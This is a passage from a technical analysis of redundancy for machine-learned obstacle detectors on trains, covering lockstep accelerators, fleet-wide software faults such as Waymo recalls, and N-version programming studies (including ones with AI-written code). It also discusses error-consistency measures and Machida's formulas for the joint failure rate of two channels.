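Caro Roca, Fornt Mas and Abella Ferrer (2023), in *Efficient diverse redundant DNNs for autonomous driving*, apply the idea to hardware by pairing a precise accelerator with a cheaper one that drops some bits of the numbers but keeps up with the first. The difference in arithmetic makes the copies diverse, so a disturbance that hits both should affect each differently. With a simple rule for comparing the results, hardware faults caused missed or false detections of only a few relatively small objects. Both accelerators read the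 same stream of data from memory, which saves capacity but means a corrupted parameter could reach both, so the memory would need its own error correction.

Abella and colleagues support this approach because an object detector can find the object without getting every bit right, so the lightweight copy only has to catch large deviations. Caro, Tabani and colleagues (2023) add in *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection* that cars can often tolerate errors on small, distant or background objects, and that a single bad frame matters little because detectors usually average their confidence over several frames.

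This reasoning does not transfer well to trains, because a train at 160 km/h needs roughly a kilometre to stop, and a person that far away appears very small in the image. A comparison rule that tolerates faults affecting only small objects would leave the most important detections unprotected. The railway would need a stricter tolerance, or full precision in both copies.

| Arrangement | Large error in one copy | Small error in one copy | One disturbance in both copies | Main cost |
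|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical accelerators in step | Detected | Detected | Missed if both change alike | Twice the hardware |
| Two identical accelerators, staggered | Detected | Detected | Detected unless the errors happen to match | Twice the hardware and a short delay |
| One accelerator, two runs on different units | Detected | Detected | Detected unless the errors happen to match | Up to twice the computing time |
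| Precise accelerator with a lower-precision one | Detected | Missed if within the tolerance | Detected if the results differ by more than the tolerance | Less than twice the hardware |

The first three rows assume that the copies match exactly when nothing is wrong.

### Why identical copies repeat learned errors

All of these arrangements check that the computer has run the model correctly. They do not check whether the model is right. The argument needs four premises:

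1. Training has finished, so the parameters no longer change.
2. Every copy has the same parameters and does the same arithmetic.
3. Every copy receives the same input.
4. No hardware fault disturbs any copy.

Every copy therefore gives the same output. If one copy gives the grey tarpaulin a score of 0.05, they all do, and the comparator finds a perfect match. So *q*, the chance that the second channel misses an obstacle the first has missed, is 1 for identical channels.

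Every current route to aviation approval requires fixed parameters, so the first premise should hold for any component an assessor is likely to see. Some detectors carry information from one frame to the next, so two copies with different histories could give different answers. But engineers who want to compare the copies have to keep those histories the same.

The copies may not do identical arithmetic, but this makes little difference to learned errors. The lower-precision accelerator calculates a rounded version of the same function, so it might give the tarpaulin 0.053 instead of 0.05, which is still far below the threshold of 0.500. Rounding could correct a miss only if the obstacle had scored just under the threshold. Designers cannot rely on hardware faults to correct learned errors either, because such faults are rare and far more likely to do harm.

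Specialists in redundancy accept this limit. Doran and Reif did not run an experiment with two identical networks because they expected it to reveal only random errors, such as flipped bits. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's tool does not cover design faults that recur in every implementation, which they say need separately developed software. Agreement between copies is therefore evidence about whether the computer is working correctly, and should not raise anyone's confidence that the track is clear.

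### Two cameras feeding one network

The premise that every copy receives the same input is the easiest to change. A railway could mount two cameras half a metre apart and give each its own copy of the detector. Shadows, reflections and the edges of objects would then fall on slightly different pixels, so one copy might detect an object the other missed.

Doran and Reif's experiments give this idea some support. Their network misread 11 test images of the digit 8. When they rotated each image through a full circle in one-degree steps, the network read each one correctly at some angles. At about 340 degrees (20 degrees in the opposite direction), it read ten of the 11 correctly. A learned error can therefore be specific to one view of an object. Caro Roca separately proposes giving two or three copies of one model slightly altered inputs, for example with a little random noise, to tolerate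 the model's own inaccuracies as well as hardware faults.

The digit experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The experimenters could identify the useful angles only because they already knew the right answer, which a system on a train would not. Turning a digit by 20 degrees also changes the image much more than a half-metre shift changes the image of an obstacle several hundred metres away. Rotating a correctly read 8 by up to 10 degrees generally made no difference to the network's answer, which suggests that small changes may seldom correct a wrong answer either.

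How much a second camera helps depends on why the detector missed the obstacle. If a branch scored 0.498 because of a patch of glare, the second camera's image may well score 0.502. If the training images contained almost no tarpaulins, both views of a tarpaulin will probably score very low. Suppose three misses in ten are borderline, like the branch, and the second camera catches half of those. It would still miss 85% of what the first camera missed, so *q* would be 0.85. Even if every miss were borderline and it still caught half, *q* would be 0.5, whereas the tolerable rate for the freight train requires *q* to be at most 0.0012.

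Successive frames from one camera have similar limits. The view changes as the train approaches, so the detector may find at 500 metres what it missed at 1,000, but by then it may be too late to stop.

A second camera is still worth having because it covers a dirty lens, a broken sensor or a loose cable. But it makes hardware faults harder to find, since the two scores may differ because of a fault or because the cameras have different views. To keep exact comparison, the railway could run a lockstepped pair behind each camera. This takes four copies of the model, all with the same gap in their training.

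### One error in every vehicle

Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) argue in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* that software is particularly prone to failures that affect several components in the same way. In a fleet, those components are spread over many vehicles. If a hundred trains each carry two identical channels, the same software release puts every learned error into all 200 channels.

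The misses are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Suppose the hundred trains average one miss every five days, but all the misses happen in low sun on wet rails, which occur together on one day in fifty. The fleet would have ten misses on that day and none on the other 49. If the misses were independent, a day with ten would practically never occur. A railway that planned for the average would be unprepared, and it would have no unaffected trains to use while engineers looked for the cause.

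Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported several faults of this kind to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 driving systems and estimates that 100% have the defect, which NHTSA (2025) describes as a risk of hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. A badly made brake part may be in only a small fraction of the cars recalled, but a software fault is in every car that runs the affected version. The later recalls are larger, partly because the fleet has grown.

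| Reported | Vehicles or systems | What the vehicles might do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drive past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drive into standing water on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter closed freeway construction zones |
| November 2026, two recalls | 4,488 | Drive in closed freeway lanes; mishandle police hand signals |

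The school-bus recall shows how quickly a fault and its remedy can spread. Waymo traced the fault to software it released from 20 August 2025 until a new version replaced it on 5 November. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, and that every affected vehicle had been updated by 17 November. A carmaker could not replace a physical part, such as a brake component, in 3,067 vehicles in twelve days. But an ineffective update also reaches every vehicle. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had solved the problem, because most of the incidents happened after it.

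Flooded roads affected two generations of the driving system at once. NHTSA (2026) says Waymo's interim remedy was to change the maps and restrict driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix. In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall over construction zones, and ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported several instances in San Francisco and Phoenix. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight similar incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. If incidents were independent and continued at the earlier rate, three or more would happen on the same day about once in 700 days. That suggests clustering but does not prove it, since the road works and the traffic also varied.

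Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States. The company also says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. That can be true even if the fleet's failures cluster, because a low average does not rule out many injuries on a single day.

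It is unclear whether learned errors caused these recalls. NHTSA attributes the faults to "the software", which combines learned models with conventional code and maps, and a planning rule could make a car enter a closed lane as easily as a missed traffic cone could. Either fault would spread through the fleet in the same way.

One proposed defence is to run different models across the fleet. *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems* (Madahar and Ashmore, 2019) considers diversity across a fleet as well as within one vehicle, and argues that machine learning may make it cheaper to produce several versions. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) lists monitoring and controlling fleet-wide diversity as an open research problem. It observed that few manufacturers, if any, had many such systems in use at the time, which is no longer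 true. It also mentions releasing updates gradually so that engineers can measure the effects, which makes a fleet diverse for a few weeks without extra development.

Permanently running two different detectors across the fleet would mainly reduce the number of misses on the worst day. If half of the hundred trains had a second detector that coped with low sun on wet rails, ten misses on the bad day would become five. But the second detector would have other weaknesses, and if it were no more accurate overall, the fleet would have as many misses in a year. The railway could withdraw one half of its trains and keep the other half running. It would also have evidence of a possible error whenever trains with different detectors passed the same object and only one of them braked. However, it would have to test and maintain two models, and the second would not help on days when both missed the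 same obstacles.

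## Why separately built versions fail together

Identical copies share every learned error, so a railway that wants a second channel to catch the first one's misses needs a different model. The obvious approach is to have a second team build it separately. Software engineers tried this with conventional programs long before neural networks became common. In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the programs on every input and acts on the majority answer.

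Advocates of running separately written programs together took the idea from hardware, where two working boards outvote a faulty third, and expected programs to behave the same way. Some also expected savings, and Knight and Leveson list their claims in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They argued that testers could presume two programs correct if they agreed, without working out the right answer to each test, and that each program could be less reliable than a single program would need to be. Someone had suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. Airbus already used two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

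All these claims depended on the programs failing independently, and earlier experiments had either assumed that they would or been unsuited to finding out.

### The 1986 experiment

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took a set of radar points, checked 15 mostly geometrical conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. A run produced 241 true-or-false results and counted as a failure if any of them was wrong. The students had fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

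Of the 27 programs, six never failed on the one million test inputs, 23 (including those six) were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

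Much of the trouble came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This shared mistake made two programs fail together on only eight inputs, so the number of shared mistakes is a poor guide to how often programs fail together. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

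Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 0.0007 of the inputs, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on 0.00004, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about 0.000001 of the inputs, more than 600 times less often than the average program.

### The dispute over the result

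Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that a classroom project without strict development rules was not N-version programming, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They said their own experiments had found hardly any identical faults. One of them, Joseph, objected to the definition of failure, because Knight and Leveson counted every input on which several programs were wrong, while a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers match.

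In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than those in any UCLA experiment that had published such figures. They argued that the UCLA group's latest study had not tested independence, because it counted faults in the programs rather than inputs on which several programs failed. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. They said that under Joseph's definition, any program could be made arbitrarily reliable by having it stop without an answer. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, that had reached the same conclusion about independence as their own. Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in that study.

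This reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Joseph's objection has some force for a train, which can safely stop when its channels disagree. But stopping on disagreement offers little protection against missed obstacles, because two detectors that both miss an obstacle agree that the track is clear.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) raises a more technical objection. Many results in the anti-missile problem are true if any one of several conditions is true, so an error in one condition is masked unless all the others are false. Since every program gets the same input, errors in different programs tend to show at the same time. Bishop estimates that this masking could make joint failures ten or a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, so the anti-missile problem may be close to a worst case. The tenfold excess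 that Knight and Leveson found is within his range.

But masking cannot be the whole explanation. The NASA programs calculated acceleration from a set of sensors, which leaves little room for masking, and they failed together anyway. Some of the causes were misunderstandings of the specification that several teams shared. Others were different faults in the part that detects broken sensors, which tended to cause simultaneous failures when a sensor's status changed. Knight and Leveson's reply gives failure rates for this study that imply a thirtyfold gain from voting, but Bishop reports that a statistically unbiased estimate found only a fourfold gain.

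Bishop also gives some support to the critics' view that the development process matters. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process, eleven of twelve programs had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance tests. After the first round, when seven were free of faults, a vote of three programs failed, on average, about 13 times less often than a single program. The stricter process produced better programs, but the gain from voting was no larger than in 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation debatable, and Lyu was one of the original critics.

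### Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function

An explanation of why separate teams' programs fail together predates the 1986 paper. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the *difficulty function*. A simple input might have a difficulty of zero, while one on which a tenth of the programs fail has a difficulty of 0.1.

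The derivation takes three steps.

1. Pick one program at random. Its chance of failing on a random input is the average of θ over all the inputs that occur in service.
2. Pick a second program at random, without regard to the first. On a given input *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and the choice of one has no effect on the other, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
3. Average over the inputs. The chance that both programs fail is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance

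average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The other term is a variance, which can't be negative, so on average two separately written programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every input is equally difficult. This holds even though step 2 assumes perfect separation between the teams. If the teams copied from each other, the programs would fail together even more often.

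Suppose separate teams built the train's two detectors, and 1% of obstacles, such as dark objects at dusk, are much harder to detect than the rest.

| Obstacles | Share of all obstacles | Chance that one detector misses | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 |
| Difficult | 1% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| All | 100% | 0.000995 | 0.0000252 |

Each detector misses about 1 obstacle in 1,000, as before. The pair misses about 1 in 40,000, whereas independent detectors would miss 1 in a million. Difficult obstacles are 1% of the total but account for half of each detector's misses. If the first detector misses an obstacle, there is therefore a 50% chance that the obstacle is difficult, and the second detector's chance of missing it, *q*, rises from 0.001 to 0.025. For the freight train, *q* can be at most 0.0012, so the pair misses about 21 times as many obstacles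 as allowed.

Adding channels helps less than it would if they failed independently. With three detectors, any of which can stop the train, all three miss about 1 obstacle in 800,000, while independent detectors would miss one in a billion. The third detector reduces misses by a factor of 20 instead of 1,000, because nearly all the obstacles that the first two both miss are difficult ones, and each detector misses one in twenty of those. At two demands a day, the failure rate with three detectors would still be slightly above the tolerable rate.

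The example also shows that the pair benefits more from reducing misses on difficult obstacles than on ordinary ones. If engineers eliminated every miss on ordinary obstacles, each detector's miss rate would halve, but the pair would still miss 1 in 40,000. If they halved the miss rate on difficult obstacles, each detector's overall miss rate would fall by only a quarter, but the pair's would fall almost fourfold. A test report that gives only the overall miss rate doesn't show which kind of obstacle an improvement came from.

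Eckhardt and Lee calculated how well majority voting works when some inputs are harder than others, using invented difficulties under which the average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with these difficulties it would take seventeen. Adding versions makes the vote worse on any input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong. For example, if 60% of programs would get an input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

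These results are averages over all the pairs or groups that the teams might have produced, and two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs. The theorem therefore gives an assessor a reason not to assume independence, but not the failure rate of the pair on the train. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model is also essentially conceptual because its parameters are so difficult to estimate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

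### Versions built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee took all programs from one population, so an input has the same difficulty for both teams. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose that one team uses method A and the other method B, and that each method has its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail on input *x* is now θ_A(*x*) × θ_B(*x*), and averaging over the inputs gives

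P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the pair fails together less often than it would if the two versions failed independently.

For the train, suppose that each method again has 1% of obstacles on which its detectors miss one in twenty, but not the same 1%. Method A might do poorly on dark objects at dusk and method B on objects in glare. If the two groups do not overlap, the pair misses about 1 obstacle in 1.3 million, slightly fewer than if the methods failed independently. If a tenth of the obstacles that are difficult for A are also difficult for B, the pair misses about 1 in 310,000. The pair matches independence when the overlap is 1%, which is what chance alone would produce, and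 meets the tolerable rate when the overlap is below about 2%.

The pair will therefore fail together less often than independent versions would only if the obstacles that are difficult for one method are, on average, easier than usual for the other. It isn't enough for the methods to differ. The formula also keeps Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that the teams have no connection beyond the input itself, so it would not hold if a labelling mistake reached both teams.

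A pair of programs built by different methods, A and B, fails together no more often than the average of an A-A pair and a B-B pair, because the squared difference between the two methods' failure probabilities on any input is never negative. But if method A is much better than method B, two A programs can still fail together less often than the mixed pair.

Bishop describes three versions of a reactor protection program written by researchers in England, Norway and Finland. For some pairs of faults, the two programs were never wrong together, because one program's wrong value was always 1 and the other's was always 0. Other pairs caused simultaneous failures far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, mostly because of gaps in the shared requirements. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish diversity that managers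 force, by requiring different tools or programming languages, from diversity that arises naturally because people work differently. Under Littlewood and Miller's model, forcing diversity makes sense only if the tools change which inputs are difficult.

### Programs written by AI

N-version programming was expensive because every version needed its own team. AI coding agents remove most of that cost and let researchers vary the method. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using five agent tools running 23 models in three programming languages. The agents received the original specification, fifteen examples and the original rule for comparing numbers. Of the 69 programs they produced, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

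| | Students' programs, 1986 | AI-written programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if programs failed independently | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

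The AI-written programs were better individually but worse in groups of three. Judging from the published totals, this is because 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 included at least two of these programs, so their votes failed on all 419 inputs. Nearly all the other groups had no failures.

The cause was a geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle can be far larger. The abstract attributes many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this mistake looks more like the 1986 ones, which Knight and Leveson attributed to a poor grasp of geometry. Using different programming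 languages gave little protection. In 81 pairs, programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful, because voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 groups never failed. That is fair for somebody who picks programs blindly. But much of the gain comes from outvoting one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the averages would be about 173 before voting and 123 after. Of the single programs, 56% never failed, compared with 68% of the groups. The acceptance test would not have helped much in choosing better programs, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests. All the programs came from models with overlapping training data, and the experiment covers a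 single problem.

A broader study from July, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, using five languages and three styles of prompt. Programs that failed basic tests were discarded. For 65.9% of the remaining pairs, joint failures were significantly more frequent than independence predicts, and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, this rose to 71.8%. The baseline treats all the tests within each of these two groups as equally difficult, so part of the excess comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. The whole excess still matters in practice, because joint failures make voting less reliable whatever their cause.

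The share of correct programs rose from 88% to 90% with votes of three and 91% with votes of five. Those gains were 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have brought, compared with only 27% and 24% when all the versions came from the same model. Mixing models helped, mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Even the best pair of models, at 97%, did not beat the strongest single model, at 98%. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, which would probably make fewer mistakes. There is some hope that those models would also share fewer failures with others, since the stronger models in the study did, but repeated programs from one strong model still tended to fail together.

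Researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw: they judged whether values on a grid were connected from overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and not from where the values were. Different failure patterns on a test set can therefore come from one misunderstanding, and a new kind of input could make all the programs that share it fail together.

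### Which premises carry over to trained models

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to trained detectors as well as to programs that people write. It requires a population of possible versions, a random choice from it, and inputs that differ in difficulty. A training procedure provides all three. The population is every detector that the procedure could produce from different random starting parameters, and the difficulty of an image is the proportion of those detectors that miss the obstacle in it.

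Engineers can estimate this proportion for trained models, which was hardly practical with human programmers. They can train a hundred detectors, run them all on a set of labelled images, and count how many miss each obstacle. An obstacle that five of them miss has a difficulty of about 0.05. The estimate applies only to that training procedure and those images, and the computing bill could be high for a large detector, but engineers could then measure the variance instead of guessing it.

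The training data and labels serve largely as a specification, because they determine what the model treats as an obstacle. If two teams train on the same images, a gap in those images affects both detectors, just as a gap in shared written requirements affects two programs. Suppose 1 obstacle in 10,000 is a kind of tarpaulin that never appears in the shared data, and every detector trained on that data misses it. The tarpaulin's difficulty is then 1, so the system misses at least 1 obstacle in 10,000, more than 80 times the tolerable rate, however many such detectors the train carries.

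Shared training data may be harder to correct than a shared specification, because programmers can ask about a specification they find unclear. According to Bishop, the teams in the NASA study asked an average of 150 questions each, and in a later experiment the coordinators sent corrections to every team as problems came up. A training procedure has no such step and fits whatever labels it receives, so two detectors that have learned the same wrong label will agree on it.

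Separate data sets remove some of this dependence, but they can still have a lot in common. Both teams might photograph the same few railway lines, follow the same written definition of an obstacle, hire the same annotation company, or start from the same network pretrained on public images. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes a similar argument about AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it. He argues that two organisations with independent staff, management and finances can still share blind spots because their models learned from the same public data. His formula for a flaw that escapes both systems has the same covariance term as Littlewood and Miller's. Ghanem treats the claim that building, defending and testing systems all fail together as a hypothesis still to be tested, although he cites measurements on pairs that are consistent with it.

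Conventional programs can be faultless, an advantage that does not carry over to machine-learned components. Six of the students' programs and 27 of the AI-written ones never failed in a million tests, and two faultless programs will outvote a faulty third on every input. If one camera detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and its partner also misses some, pairing them helps only to the extent that they miss different obstacles. Some safety arguments rely on a channel that may be perfect, but that channel has to be much simpler than a neural network.

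Littlewood and Miller's premise is therefore the most important one for a pair of learned channels, and also the least safe to assume. Training different network designs on the same photographs may help no more than using different programming languages did for the circle problem, if the same photographs are difficult for every design. Measures of error overlap can show whether a particular pair of detectors does better, provided the test images include the difficult obstacles.

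## Making models differ and measuring whether they do

Two detectors protect a train against learned errors only if they miss different obstacles. Engineers can change almost any step in developing the second model, but a change helps only if it affects the cause of the misses. Delseny and colleagues split a trained model's error into three parts. *Approximation error* arises because the chosen type of model cannot represent the right answer exactly, and *estimation error* because the training data are only a sample of what the model will meet. *Optimisation error* arises because training settles on parameters that are not the best available for those data. Sensor and rounding errors add to these. A second model with a new structure but the same training data may therefore repeat every error that came from the data.

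### Ways to make models differ

| What differs | Errors it can separate | What the two models still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Data, labels, structure, sensor |
| Structure or learning algorithm | Patterns that one type of model represents badly | Data, labels, sensor |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one collection | The written definition of an obstacle, the sensor |
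| Camera position | Glare, a dirty lens, an object hidden from one angle | Everything learned, if both cameras feed the same model |
| Type of sensor | Darkness, camouflage, reflections | The definition of an obstacle, some bad weather |
| Team | One group's misunderstandings and coding mistakes | Requirements, and often data |
| Tool chain | Wrong padding, overflow, compiler bugs | Everything learned |

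Changing the seed, which sets the random starting parameters, is the easiest way to make models differ, but measurements don't support the claim that the resulting models make independent errors. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests changing the seed or training on different subsets of the data, and describes ensembles of this kind as combining models that make independent errors. The two image classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained from different starting parameters were each wrong on 21.7% of the images. If their disagreements split evenly, each classifier shared about three-quarters of its errors with the other, compared with about a fifth for independent classifiers.

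Separate training data can do more, but Machida points out in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* that in practice engineers use all their data to build the best single model. If a railway divides 200,000 images between two detectors, each will probably miss more obstacles than one detector trained on all of them. Resampling one collection is cheaper, and Prastalo and Jablonka found that it changes many answers, but no sample will include an object that is missing from the collection.

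Giving each channel a different type of sensor is the approach with the best physical justification. LiDAR measures distance with its own laser light, so a grey tarpaulin at dusk doesn't blend into the background as it does for a camera. *Perception Simplex* (2022) goes further and checks a learned detector with a conventional LiDAR algorithm that engineers can analyse, so the two channels differ in method as well as sensor. Few studies have measured how often both channels in such a pair miss the same object.

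The best evidence on separate teams still comes from conventional software, where programs written by different teams failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Different tool chains expose implementation faults. Machida cites work that found bugs in learning software by comparing several implementations of the same algorithm. But different tool chains don't help when neither model has learned to recognise an object, such as a tarpaulin.

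### Measuring shared errors

Machida trained several models on the same 60,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 others. The models included a convolutional network (the usual type for images), a deeper convolutional network, a dense network without convolutions, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. His totals are enough to calculate four measures of how much two models' errors overlap.

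- The *share of common errors*, α, is the number of inputs that both models get wrong, divided by the number that the more accurate model gets wrong.
- *Coverage* is the proportion of inputs that at least one model gets right.
- *Certainty* is the proportion that all the models get right.
- *Error consistency*, κ, is agreement beyond chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers.

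To calculate κ, take the proportion of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, subtract the proportion expected if they erred independently, and divide by the largest value that the difference could have:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means that errors coincide as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always coincide.

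| Convolutional network (109 errors) paired with | Partner's errors | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent | α | Coverage | Certainty | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 3 | 75% | 99.18% | 96.80% | 0.40 |
| Dense network | 155 | 56 | 2 | 51% | 99.44% | 97.92% | 0.42 |
| Deeper convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 1 | 52% | 99.54% | 98.48% | 0.46 |

All three pairs share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent, but κ ranks the pairs in the wrong order for safety. The random forest repeats three-quarters of the convolutional network's errors, and these two models are both wrong more often than any other pair. κ still rates the forest as the most different partner because the forest makes many extra mistakes of its own, which count as disagreement.

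Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, κ can be read as the proportion of answers that one copies from the other, with the rest drawn at random. When their accuracies differ, that difference limits how high κ can go. Suppose detector A misses 1% of obstacles and detector B misses 10%, including every one that A misses. B adds no protection beyond A's, yet κ is only 0.17.

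For very accurate detectors the scale is also misleading. If both miss a fraction *f* of obstacles, and *q* is again the chance that one misses an obstacle the other has missed, the definition reduces to

κ = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

The pair of train detectors with *f* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.025 has κ = 0.024. Most researchers would call that independent, but the pair misses about 21 times as many obstacles as the freight train's target allows. A pair that just met the target would have κ = 0.0002. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 test images, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. With few images and nearly perfect models, their estimates were also too low on average, since κ is always 0 in a sample where one model makes no mistakes. This bias is dangerous because it makes two models look more different than they are.

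A safety assessor is better off with the raw counts: how many obstacles each detector missed, and how many both did.

### Machida's formulas for two channels

In *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, Machida describes three ways to build a pair of models. Here *f*_A and *f*_B are the error rates of models A and B, and A is at least as accurate as B.

If two models receive one input, they fail together when it lies in the overlap of their error sets. By the definition of α,

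P(both fail) = α × *f*_A

If one model receives two inputs, such as views from two cameras, the pair fails when the model is wrong on both. Let β be the chance that A is wrong on the second view, given that it was wrong on the first. Then

P(both fail) = β × *f*_A

Machida's results on digit images give an idea of β. He reran the convolutional network on copies of the test images that he had shifted by two pixels, rotated by 20 degrees or altered by adding noise. Of the 109 digits it originally misclassified, it also misclassified 64% after the shift, 70% after the rotation and 85% with noise. On a set of Belgian traffic signs, a network of the same design misclassified three of the 45 stop signs, and it misclassified the same three in every altered version.

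Model A receives the first of two views, and model B receives the second. If A is wrong on its view, there are two possible cases for the second view.

1. A would be wrong on the second view too, which has probability β. Within A's error set, B is wrong on a fraction α, so this case contributes β × α.
2. A would be right on the second view, which has probability 1 − β. B's errors outside A's error set make up *f*_B − α*f*_A of all inputs, and the inputs that A gets right make up 1 − *f*_A. So B is wrong on a fraction (*f*_B − α*f*_A) / (1 − *f*_A) of them.

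Adding the cases and multiplying by the chance that A was wrong in the first place gives

P(both fail) = *f*_A × [ βα + (1 − β)(*f*_B − α*f*_A) / (1 − *f*_A) ]

which simplifies to

P(both fail) = *f*_A × [ α(β − *f*_A) + (1 − β)*f*_B ] / (1 − *f*_A)

The formula gives the expected result in three special cases. If the views are unrelated, β equals *f*_A, the α term vanishes and the result is *f*_A × *f*_B, the product of the error rates. If the views are identical, β is 1 and the result is α × *f*_A, the same as for two models on one input. If the two models are identical, α is 1, *f*_B equals *f*_A, and the result is β × *f*_A.

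The paper and Machida's (2019) presentation slides both end with a shorter expression, *f*_A × [(β − *f*_A)α + *f*_B]. It agrees with the longer formula when the views are unrelated, but not in general. With error rates of 0.2, α = 0.5 and identical views, the shorter expression gives a joint failure rate of 0.12 instead of the correct 0.10.

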